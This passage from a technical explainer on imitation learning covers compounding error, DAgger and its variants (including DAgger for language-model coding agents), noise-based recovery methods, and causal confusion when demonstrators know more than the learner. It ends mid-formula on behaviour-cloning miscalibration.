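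Foster, Block and Misra also showed that, without further assumptions about the policies, a learner that can question the expert during its own runs has no general advantage. For example, suppose one drive in 1,000 takes place in snow, snow calls for different steering throughout, and the learner cannot work out the right steering from other drives. After 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 37 per cent chance that none included snow. A learner that asks questions during 1,000 drives of its own can find out what to do in states its mistakes create, but it has the same chance of never meeting snow, because its driving does not affect the weather. If it guesses wrong about how to steer in snow, it will make mistakes throughout every snowy drive, even though an expert could correct each one immediately.

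In experiments that varied the horizon, the cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and shrank slightly in Beamrider, an Atari game. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled actions, which may explain the improvement. These results support the theory where realizability is plausible, but they are weaker evidence about a network that cannot represent what a human driver does.

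### When more demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes according to what the network can represent and which states the expert visits. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data its error rate approaches zero, leaving little error to compound. For this regime, they advise collecting as much data as possible and using a flexible enough network.

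In the other two regimes, some error remains however much data the engineers collect. For example, single pictures do not show speed, so a network that steers from them cannot fully match a driver who takes bends differently at different speeds. Imperfect optimisation and restrictions that keep a network simple can also leave some error.

The hard regime combines this remaining error with states that the expert never visits. If the driver never comes near the kerb, no amount of her driving will include the recoveries that Pomerleau had to generate. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the error must then grow quadratically in the worst case unless the learner can ask the expert further questions.

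Between these lies what they call the "Goldilocks" regime, in which the network cannot match the expert exactly but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. They measure coverage with a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state. If the learner spends 5 per cent of its time near the kerb and the expert 0.5 per cent, $C$ is at least 10. The extra cost of plain cloning is then at most

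$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and $C = 10$, this bound is 1 step, while the quadratic bound alone gives 10. If the expert never goes near the kerb, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains.

In this regime, engineers with a good simulator can reduce the loss without asking the expert anything more. They run the current network in the simulator, estimate the ratio of how often it visits each demonstrated state to how often the expert did, and multiply the training penalty for that state by this ratio. In the example, the pictures near the kerb would count ten times as much. They then retrain the network and repeat the process, because the new network visits different states. A network that cannot be accurate everywhere becomes accurate where it will drive. The bound improves to $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where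 $\varepsilon$ is now the reweighted error and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratios. Reweighting does not help in states with no recorded action, because they have no training penalty to multiply.

Spencer and colleagues could not demonstrate the benefit on standard benchmarks because plain cloning already did too well there. They trained reinforcement-learning agents to serve as experts and gave the cloning algorithm 25 runs from each. Averaged over seven repetitions, the clone matched the expert's score of 500 on balancing a pole, and scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The largest gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186, though its results varied widely. Some earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, but the same experiments gave reasonable scores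 when repeated with better optimisation and different networks.

Spencer and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and do not test compounding error. The same objection limits what the Walker2d experiment by Foster, Block and Misra can show about harder tasks. Spencer and colleagues also speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice and call for benchmarks that could test this.

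### Small errors in continuous actions

The favourable result for the logarithmic loss relies on matching the expert's action exactly, which is reasonable when the action is a choice among a few buttons. But a steering angle can take infinitely many values, and a network that predicts 2.01 degrees when the expert chose 2.00 has not matched the expert's action. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this limitation for a simple class of functions. After $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can predict the output to within about $1/n$, but its prediction is still inexact with probability 1. With continuous actions, every step therefore contains a small error, and its effect depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies it.

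A learner's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the state changes smoothly and without randomness, and the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. In some systems of this kind, the error grows this way for any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the policy's actions, as in the bell-curve model of a steering angle, does not help. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can try out policies in the environment.

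The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one choice of their parameters, the state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, the agent can push each of them, and the next value of $x$ is

$$\text{system 1: } 1.5x + 0.75y + a_x, \qquad \text{system 2: } -0.875x + 0.75y + a_x,$$

where $a_x$ is the push on $x$. In system 1, the next value of $y$ is $-0.75x$ plus the push on $y$; in system 2, it is the push alone. Both systems settle down by themselves. In system 1, a displacement in $x$ grows at first, but it drives $y$ in the opposite direction, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

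The demonstrations show the expert only at $x = 0$, where it chooses $a_x = -0.75y$ in both systems. Near $x = 0$, a smooth learner that copies this will choose $a_x = kx - 0.75y$, but it has no data about the number $k$. The copied term cancels the influence of $y$ on $x$, which removes the mechanism that kept system 1 stable. Each step then multiplies $x$ by $1.5 + k$ in system 1 and by $-0.875 + k$ in system 2. Errors shrink in system 1 only if $k$ is between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and in system 2 only if $k$ is between $-0.125$ and $1.875$, so no value of $k$ works for both. The best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, magnifies errors by 18.75 per cent per step in either system, so a displacement of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 41 steps.

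The initial displacement comes from another region of the state space, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. Any small error there leaves $x$ slightly nonzero. The learner could avoid the instability by not copying the expert along $y$, but then it would make a substantial error on the demonstrated states.

The errors can grow even when the learner can represent the expert's policy (realizability). The easy regime of Spencer and colleagues assumes unlimited data, but here a finite number of demonstrations always leaves a small error for the system to magnify. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if disturbances can grow when nobody acts, exponential growth can be unavoidable for any policy learned from recordings alone, even one that is random or remembers the past. These are worst-case results, and cloning did well on Walker2d, which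 also has continuous actions.

### Richer policies and wider data

For systems that settle down by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues found that less simple policies can avoid the error growth that their construction forces on simple ones. A policy with memory can use the response of $x$ to its first push to identify the system and adjust later pushes.

Randomness can also help if it depends on the state. Suppose a single coordinate is multiplied at each step by either 1.2 or $-1.2$, and the learner does not know the sign. A policy that makes a new random guess of the sign at each step cancels the displacement with probability one half and otherwise multiplies it by 2.4. The probability that the displacement is still nonzero after eight steps is $1/256$. If the displacement starts at 0.001 and damage is capped at 1 per run, the expected damage never exceeds about 0.004. A smooth deterministic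 policy reaches the cap after 38 steps for at least one of the two signs.

Two techniques from robotics have related effects. In action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. Because the policy cannot react to its own errors during the chunk, a stable system has time to damp them. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, so it can assign probability to several separate actions. Researchers usually recommend diffusion policies for copying experts who solve a task in several ways, but the theory suggests they also help when the expert uses only one.

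Simchowitz and colleagues tested these techniques on their difficult system. Ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. As the ordinary clone trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in actual runs rose, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. Purely random pushes eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the errors they caused did not accumulate. The researchers designed the system to make simple policies fail, and they describe the evidence for the richer ones as preliminary.

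Even ordinary cloning can avoid the problem if the recordings cover small displacements in every direction, because the demonstrations then determine the missing number $k$. If the policies are also smooth and the expert keeps the system stable, the learner's error exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows only linearly with the horizon, even for systems that would be unstable without the expert. Engineers can obtain such data by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording, provided the noise can move the system in every direction.

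More recordings of the same undisturbed behaviour are a poor substitute for recordings that include disturbances. Under the main theorem, errors can grow by 5 per cent per step, which multiplies them by about 131 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. If the initial error falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, keeping the final error the same when the horizon doubles from 100 to 200 steps would require about 131 times as many demonstrations.

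## Asking the expert what to do in states the agent reaches

Engineers can fill the gaps in a driver's recordings by letting the network drive, recording the states it reaches, and asking the driver what she would have done in each one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

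### DAgger step by step

In the lane-keeping example, DAgger works as follows:

1. The driver drives, and the engineers train a first network on the recording.
2. The car then drives under a mixture of driver and network. At each step of round $i$, the driver's action goes to the wheels with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the network's does: $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$.
3. For every state in that round, the driver gives the action she would take, whoever was steering at the time.
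4. The engineers add these pairs of state and action to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. They train a new network on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After the last round, they keep the network that performs best in validation.

The mixture is optional and is meant to limit the time spent in states that only the first, clumsy networks visit. In the simplest version, the expert drives the first round alone and the network drives all later ones. Another version halves the expert's share each round. Even a small share affects most long drives. If the expert has a 5 per cent chance of acting at each step, the network completes a 100-step drive unaided only 0.6 per cent of the time.

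Keeping the old data means each new network has to suit all the states seen so far, not just the latest ones. But keeping it is not essential. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), the same guarantee holds for any learning rule with a property called no regret, including some forms of gradient descent applied to each new batch of data.

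### What the guarantee assumes

Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the average loss of a policy $\pi$, measured against the expert's labels, in the states that network $i$ visits when it drives alone. A learning rule has no regret if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\leq\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi) + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

The left side is the average loss of the networks, each in the states that it produced itself. The minimum on the right, which we can call $\varepsilon_N$, is the loss of the best single policy that someone could have picked afterwards with all the data in hand. The smallest of $N$ numbers cannot exceed their average, so at least one network has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ in its own states. If the loss is at least as large as the probability of disagreeing with the expert, the recoverability bound gives

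$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\leq\; u\,T\,(\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N),$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert acts from then on. For suitable losses, $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so about $uT$ rounds reduce its contribution to a constant.

Ross and colleagues prove this for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards everywhere. The loss can be strongly convex for a linear steering rule, but it generally isn't for a neural network. The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in their bound grows with $u^2T^2$. The proof allows the mixture as long as the expert's average share tends to zero.

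The guarantee also depends on $\varepsilon_N$, which is small only if one policy can match the expert in the states of every round. That can be much harder than matching her in the middle of the lane. If a simple network cannot do both, DAgger may improve its recoveries but make it less accurate in ordinary driving.

### Karts and obstacles

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert provided the correct joystick position for each image. In each of 20 rounds, DAgger collected one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

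Plain cloning did not improve with more laps because the expert's laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

In a test on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned policy had no example of how to get free when it ended up pressed against one, as it often did. DAgger collected these positions and learned to escape from them. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 when the expert's share of the moves was halved each round, and 2,980 when the learner played alone after the first round.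 Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's occasional moves freed Mario and so made the data more varied.

### The learner's states and the expert's actions

DAgger is a form of action relabelling. The states are on-policy for the network that visited them, but the expert supplies the actions, which the learner might never have chosen.

The expert's labels show what the expert would have done, but not how bad the learner's own action was. A two-degree steering error receives the same penalty on a wide road as beside a ditch. The data also don't show what would have happened after the expert's action, unless the expert was in control at that moment.

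The procedure also requires people to steer a car that does not respond to them. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, watches the car, and adjusts. If the wheel is disconnected, the car keeps drifting however far she turns it, so she may turn it much further than she would on a real drive. The recording then stores the exaggerated angle as the correct action. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes corrective labelling as tedious and cites earlier work by Laskey and others that found it difficult for people.

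When the expert is given control at random steps, the constant switching between human and policy can also make the system oscillate, which makes it hard to give useful corrections (Wang and Kantor, 2026, *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*). HG-DAgger avoids this by letting the human decide when to take over and when to hand back control.

Running a half-trained policy on a real machine can also be dangerous. Laskey and colleagues tested DAgger in simulation on Humanoid, a two-legged figure with 17 controls. The policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80 per cent less reward than the expert.

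### Disturbing the expert

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) keeps the human in control but adds random noise to her commands. If she is driving a car and the noise pushes it towards the kerb, she steers back, so the recording includes a recovery. The learner is trained on the action she intended, without the noise. The states are still off-policy for the learner, but they cover a wider band around her usual path, and she can feel the effect of each correction.

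The noise should resemble the mistakes that the learner will make. Laskey and colleagues first collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them. They then compare its actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations and estimate the covariance of the differences:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\pi_\theta(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)\big(\pi_\theta(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

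For a single steering angle, the covariance is the mean squared error. For several controls, it also captures which ones tend to go wrong together. The researchers can scale it up, because a policy usually makes larger errors on its own runs than on recorded ones. If the typical steering error is 2 degrees, tripling the variance gives noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees. They collect new demonstrations with this noise and retrain on all the data.

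Laskey and colleagues' theoretical case for the noise is fairly weak. They bound the gap between the loss on the noisy demonstrations and the loss on the learner's own runs by a measure of how much the two distributions differ. Without noise, this measure is infinite as soon as the learner deviates from a deterministic expert, and Gaussian noise makes it finite. This improves the bound but does not prove that the policy improves. The argument also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert acts. They also say that noise does not help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

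DART matched DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained policy as the expert. On the Humanoid task, it used a third of DAgger's computing time and reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5 per cent.

Four people with robotics experience then trained a real Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other items in a cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition, so every policy trained on 40. Policies trained with DART succeeded in 79 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent for plain cloning. Doubling the variance of the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because the disturbances made the robot harder to control. The study did not test DAgger with human labels, so it shows that people can provide useful recoveries under noise, but not that these are better than labels people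 give when they aren't controlling the robot.

### Displacing recorded behaviour

Another option is to leave the expert undisturbed and compute the recoveries afterwards, as Pomerleau did with his shifted pictures. Pomerleau set the size of the shifts by hand, while Policy-Calibrated DAgger estimates it from the policy's errors.

The method does run the learner. Wang and Kantor first train a diffusion policy on demonstrations, then let it act while an expert intervenes when necessary. They calibrate the noise after these interventions, without asking the expert for anything more. The calibration has two parts:

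- To find the shape of the errors, they compare the policy's predicted actions with the expert's at points along each recorded intervention.
- To find their size, they add a limited amount of noise to the expert's recorded actions and let the policy remove it. With little noise, the result stays close to the expert's actions, and with more noise it moves towards the policy's own choice. They run such blends in a simulator at 13 noise levels, measure how far the robot settles from the recorded path, and extrapolate to the policy acting alone.

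Running the policy without this guidance would give a misleading size, because the policy might go around an obstacle on the other side. The distance between the two paths would then not measure the policy's accuracy.

Wang and Kantor next pick states near the recorded intervention, displaced by the estimated amount. A simple controller calculates a smooth way back to the expert's path, keeping accelerations within the range seen in the demonstrations. They then train the policy on these recoveries and the original data.

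They tested the method on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0 per cent of trials. Expert interventions raised this to 79.9 per cent after one round and 87.3 per cent after five. Adding the calibrated recoveries raised those figures to 82.0 and 89.3 per cent. The average gain over interventions alone was 2.8 percentage points.

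The method performed about as well as the best fixed noise level, which the researchers could find only by trying several. The best level fell as the policy improved, which supports matching the noise to the learner's current errors.

In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, calibrated recoveries gave 68.8 per cent after one round and 63.4 after two, compared with 57.4 and 58.1 for interventions alone. These are averages over three repetitions, with standard errors of 4 to 6 points. The displaced training examples also kept the original camera image, so it did not match the arm's supposed position. In both tasks, the expert was a path-planning program with privileged information, and no human took part.

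In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) teach a policy to recover without any new interaction. Their method, PARS (Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision), is for policies that predict a sequence of actions, here 20 at a time. It slightly alters the robot's recorded joint positions and requires only the last 10 predicted positions to match the demonstration, so the policy can use the first 10 to return to it.

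Suppose a joint moves from 30 to 40 degrees in a demonstration, and PARS changes the starting position to 32. Copying the original 10-degree movement would take the joint to 42. The target endpoint in PARS is still 40, so the policy has to correct for the extra 2 degrees on the way. Ordinary noise augmentation keeps the original actions as the target for all 20 steps, which mainly teaches the policy to ignore the displacement.

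Park and Lee tested PARS with six kinds of policy on 51 simulated manipulation tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task. PARS raised average success by 6.7 to 11.8 points, depending on the policy, while ordinary noise augmentation changed it by −3.1 to +3.2 points. The PARS scores use the best augmentation setting for each task, which probably overstates the gain. In separate checks, they started from states that the original policies had drifted into. PARS brought four of the policies closer to the demonstrated positions and reduced further drift in the other two, which were based on diffusion.

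These displacements cover only errors the designers can describe in advance. PARS changes the robot's recorded joint positions but leaves the objects where they were, so it creates no example of what to do after knocking over a bottle. Letting the learner act in the real environment can reveal such mistakes even if nobody predicted them.

### DAgger for language-model agents

A language model that fixes software also influences which states it reaches later. If it misreads an error message and edits the wrong file, it makes every later decision from a history that a better programmer would not have produced. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to this problem, counting each turn, with its reasoning and tool call, as one action.

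The teacher was the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B, and the students were two smaller models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each turn, either the teacher's or the student's action, chosen at random, went to the environment. The teacher supplied a target action for every turn, whichever action was used, and the student trained to reproduce it token by token. The process ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each.

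Li and colleagues tried a second way of sharing control, taken from AggreVaTe, a 2014 algorithm by Ross and Bagnell. The student starts the task and the teacher finishes it. The student's part lasts a random number of turns, up to 40, and longer parts become more common as training progresses. The teacher again labels every turn, including the student's.

Li and colleagues tested on 466 of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model solves a problem if its code changes pass the tests.

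| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the smaller student, DAgger-style training solved about 18 more problems than on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less even, because supervised fine-tuning used only the teacher's 684 successful runs, while the DAgger-style method started from 2,560 runs and discarded only those without a valid submission. But Li and colleagues also compared the methods at matched sample budgets on 100 of the problems. Supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20 per cent and then fell to 19, while DAgger-style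 training continued to improve to 26.

The teacher's share of the turns fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 80 in the second and stayed at 60 after that. On average, the teacher took about 72 per cent of the turns. At a share of 60 per cent, the chance that the student takes all five turns in a given stretch of five is about 1 per cent, so the states were far from fully on-policy. The experiment supports mixing states from the teacher and the student, but it does not test DAgger's guarantee, because the guarantee requires the teacher's share to tend to zero.

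### Divergence and failures

To test whether the gain came from reduced covariate shift, Li and colleagues let each version of the 4B student attempt 100 training-environment tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's. Their measure was the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}\right],$$

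where $a$ is now a single token and $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy. The value is zero if the two models agree completely in the states that the student visits.

With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With both mixed methods, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 samples. The later rise with supervised fine-tuning is consistent with covariate shift, although overfitting to the teacher's runs could also contribute.

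Li and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, classify the failed attempts. The untrained 4B student submitted a solution for only 52.1 per cent of the problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 97.6 per cent and DAgger-style training to 97.9 per cent, so DAgger-style training's advantage came from better solutions, not more submissions. Syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3 per cent of the submitted solutions that failed after supervised fine-tuning and 15.9 per cent after DAgger-style training.

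The paper also reports fewer repetitive loops. Among runs without a submission, loops made up 44.3 per cent after on-policy distillation and 22.7 per cent after DAgger-style training. These groups contain only about 7 and 10 runs, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Using a model as the teacher avoids the problems people have with labelling. The model receives the same history as the student and generates the next turn, as it does when it works alone. It does not need feedback from a steering wheel or get tired, although each label takes computing time. The results therefore do not show that people could label thousands of turns equally well.

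Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had already combined student and expert models on software tasks by having the student begin a run and the expert take over partway through. They use the environment's reward to select runs for supervised fine-tuning and conclude that effective training needs both expert demonstrations and on-policy data. The AggreVaTe-style variant of Li and colleagues collects runs in much the same way. It outperformed supervised fine-tuning for both students but did less well than mixing turn by turn, which gives the student's mistakes less time to accumulate before the teacher acts.

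### When the expert's label may be useless

An expert's advice may be of little use in a state that she would never enter. If the car cannot recover, as on the narrow causeway, learning the expert's label only uses up some of the network's limited capacity, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound for cloning. Having the expert help early and stopping a run once the car cannot recover both reduce the number of such states collected.

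Lauffer and colleagues choose runs by their outcome, which removes many mistakes that the expert could not repair. It also removes hard mistakes that the expert could have repaired on another attempt, so the remaining data may contain mostly easy recoveries.

In other states a repair is possible but the expert does not know it. A driver who has never skidded may steer the wrong way, and DAgger would store her guess as the correct action. Language-model teachers have the same weakness. In the study by Li and colleagues, the teacher attempted the 2,338 training tasks itself and had only 684 successful runs, or 29 per cent, even though it did not start from another model's mistakes. The students still improved, so labels from a fallible teacher can be useful on average. A more direct test would let the teacher finish the task from each kind of state it labels and count how often it succeeds.

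Some indirect evidence suggests that supervision is less useful after a bad start. With about 3,000 samples, on-policy distillation solved 13 per cent of the 100 test problems, while both mixed methods solved 20 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to early student runs that had already gone wrong. But the approaches also use different training signals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the states.

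Even a correct label can mislead the learner, because it is the right action for someone who will keep acting as the expert would. A skilled driver may enter a bend fast because she can control the slide that follows. A network that copies her speed but cannot control the slide would do better to brake, which she would never recommend for herself.

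## When the demonstrator knows or can do things the agent cannot

More recordings and expert labels can cover states the agent has not seen, but they may not help when the driver's actions depend on information or skill the agent lacks. She might brake for a siren that the camera cannot record, or take a bend at a speed at which the network cannot control the car. Imitation can then fail even with unlimited demonstrations.

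### Two doors

A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The demonstrator knows where it is and always opens that door. The recordings show which door she opened and that she found the prize, but not what she knew beforehand. An agent that learns to imitate these recordings perfectly opens each door half the time, as she did, but finds the prize only half the time. More recordings would not help, because they would only confirm the same frequencies.

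Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a two-box version of this problem to describe a second, avoidable error. In every recording where the demonstrator opens the left box, the prize is inside. A model trained to predict such sequences therefore predicts the prize with certainty once it has chosen the left box itself, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model uses its own action as evidence of where the prize is.

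Let $\theta$ be the prize's location and $a$ the door that opens. For someone watching the demonstrator, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = \text{left} \mid a = \text{left}) = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Her choice is evidence because her knowledge caused it. The imitator's choice has no such cause, so the right calculation is

$$P(\theta = \text{left} \mid do(a = \text{left})) = P(\theta = \text{left}) = \tfrac12.$$

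The $do$ notation comes from causal inference and marks an action that someone imposes rather than observes. An agent can learn from the effects of its action, such as what it finds behind the door, but not from the fact that it took the action.

### Repeating a wrong choice

The error can last for a whole run. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert playing five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

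Suppose an imitator without this knowledge picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20 per cent to about 8. If the imitator also counts its choice as though the expert had made it, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac13.$$

A second losing pull of the same machine raises it to one half. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, an imitator that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of each run.

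In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how reliable the expert and the feedback were in a similar problem. After 2,000 steps, an imitator that did not treat its own choices as evidence matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. An imitator that treated them as evidence succeeded at some reliability settings and failed at others, with a sharp boundary between the two.

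Bayes' rule explains the boundary. In the slot-machine example, each choice multiplies the odds in favour of that machine by 6, and a loss divides them by only 3. If the best machine paid out 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, a loss would divide the odds by 19 and the imitator would soon switch machines. The error is also less harmful when the expert is less reliable, because her choices are weaker evidence.

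### When history reveals the hidden fact

Behaviour cloning encourages this error because the expert chose all the past actions in its training data. With DAgger, the expert labels histories that contain the learner's own choices. Ortega and colleagues propose the same arrangement and call it "counterfactual teaching". They note that DAgger's usual advantage shrinks as the learner becomes able to match the expert exactly. But if the expert knows a hidden fact, the learner still needs her labels, no matter how flexible its network is or how many recordings it has.

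The recordings alone cannot replace these answers. If the demonstrator opened the left door and the agent opens the right one, the recording does not show what happens next. A different recording in which the right door opens cannot fill the gap, because the prize was in a different place in that recording.

Swamy and colleagues show that an agent that trains on its own runs can match the expert's average reward per step on long runs if the hidden fact stays fixed during a run, the agent's observations reveal it over time, and early mistakes can be repaired. A few early mistakes then hardly affect the average. The guarantee for cloning is weaker because its bound adds up the errors from the whole run. In some problems, early mistakes keep a cloned policy permanently below the expert.

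The experiments used simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed and the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In another, the learner received the target after 200 steps. Adding a history of the last five steps made the cloned policies worse on average, but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. Late in a run, DAgger's policy predicted the expert's actions better with this history than without it.

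Some hidden facts cannot be inferred from the history. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the imitator has only pictures. The paper presents an algorithm that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation is possible when the demonstrator and imitator observe different things, and finds a suitable policy if it is.

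An expert's labels can also fail to teach an agent to look for information. Suppose the imitator could look through a keyhole for the prize before choosing a door. The demonstrator would never do this or recommend it, because she already knows where the prize is. A learner that received a reward for finding the prize could learn to use the keyhole by trial and error.

### The brake light

Extra information can also make an imitator perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. A second network is trained on the same pictures with the dashboard masked. Both networks have low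 training error, but only the second drives well.

This is causal confusion, also called causal misidentification. De Haan and colleagues produced it in five standard tasks by adding the previous action to the learner's input. In Pong, this addition lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play.

They also cite driving experiments by Dequan Wang and others, in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. But when the two networks drove in a realistic video game, the one that received past positions covered 46 per cent less distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

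In the brake-light example, the camera can record everything the expert uses, so sufficiently varied data could correct the mistake, as Spencer and colleagues argued about copying previous actions. But if the pedestrian is outside the camera's view, the brake light remains the best available clue no matter how many recordings the engineers collect.

De Haan and colleagues use experiments to identify the real causes of the expert's actions. An input with $n$ separate features has $2^n$ possible sets of causes. The researchers train one network with randomly chosen features hidden, so that it can act on any of these sets. They then compare the rewards that policies based on different sets earn, or ask the expert about states where those policies disagree. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the right features. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games,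 and the method depends on first separating an image into meaningful features.

Other researchers have tried to avoid such interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings and assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action. Swamy and colleagues object that such methods lack strong guarantees because preventing compounding errors requires interacting with the environment.

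De Haan and colleagues point out that setting the brake light by hand and watching the driver would show that the light does not affect her braking. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) only need to set the state in which a run begins. Their algorithm uses these interventions to decide which inputs to hide, without querying the expert further or using a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to two small control problems.

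### Confounded demonstrations

A confounder is a variable that influences both an action and its outcome. If it is missing from the recordings, the action can appear to have an effect that it does not have. In an example from Shao (2025), *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner without data on the holidays may infer that higher prices increase sales.

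One remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through the action. For example, fuel prices affect what airlines charge but not how many people want to travel, so changes in ticket prices caused by fuel prices show how buyers respond to price.

Shao extends related methods to imitation when the expert knows only some of the hidden variables. The imitator should use the history to recover what the expert knew without being misled by the remaining noise. Shao expresses both requirements as a set of equations, derives guarantees for an algorithm that solves them using only recorded data, and reports better results than earlier methods.

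These guarantees are consistent with the conclusion by Ortega and colleagues that recordings are not enough in general. Ortega and colleagues allow for learning from recordings with added assumptions about the hidden variable, and Shao's method makes such assumptions.

### Writers who know more than the model

A language model faces the two-door problem when a person writes its training answers. Suppose the writer is asked where a small town is and names the county because she knows it. A model that does not know the county can still learn to answer such questions by confidently naming one.

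Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains this with a formula. If $h$ stands for what the writer knew, the probability of a text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

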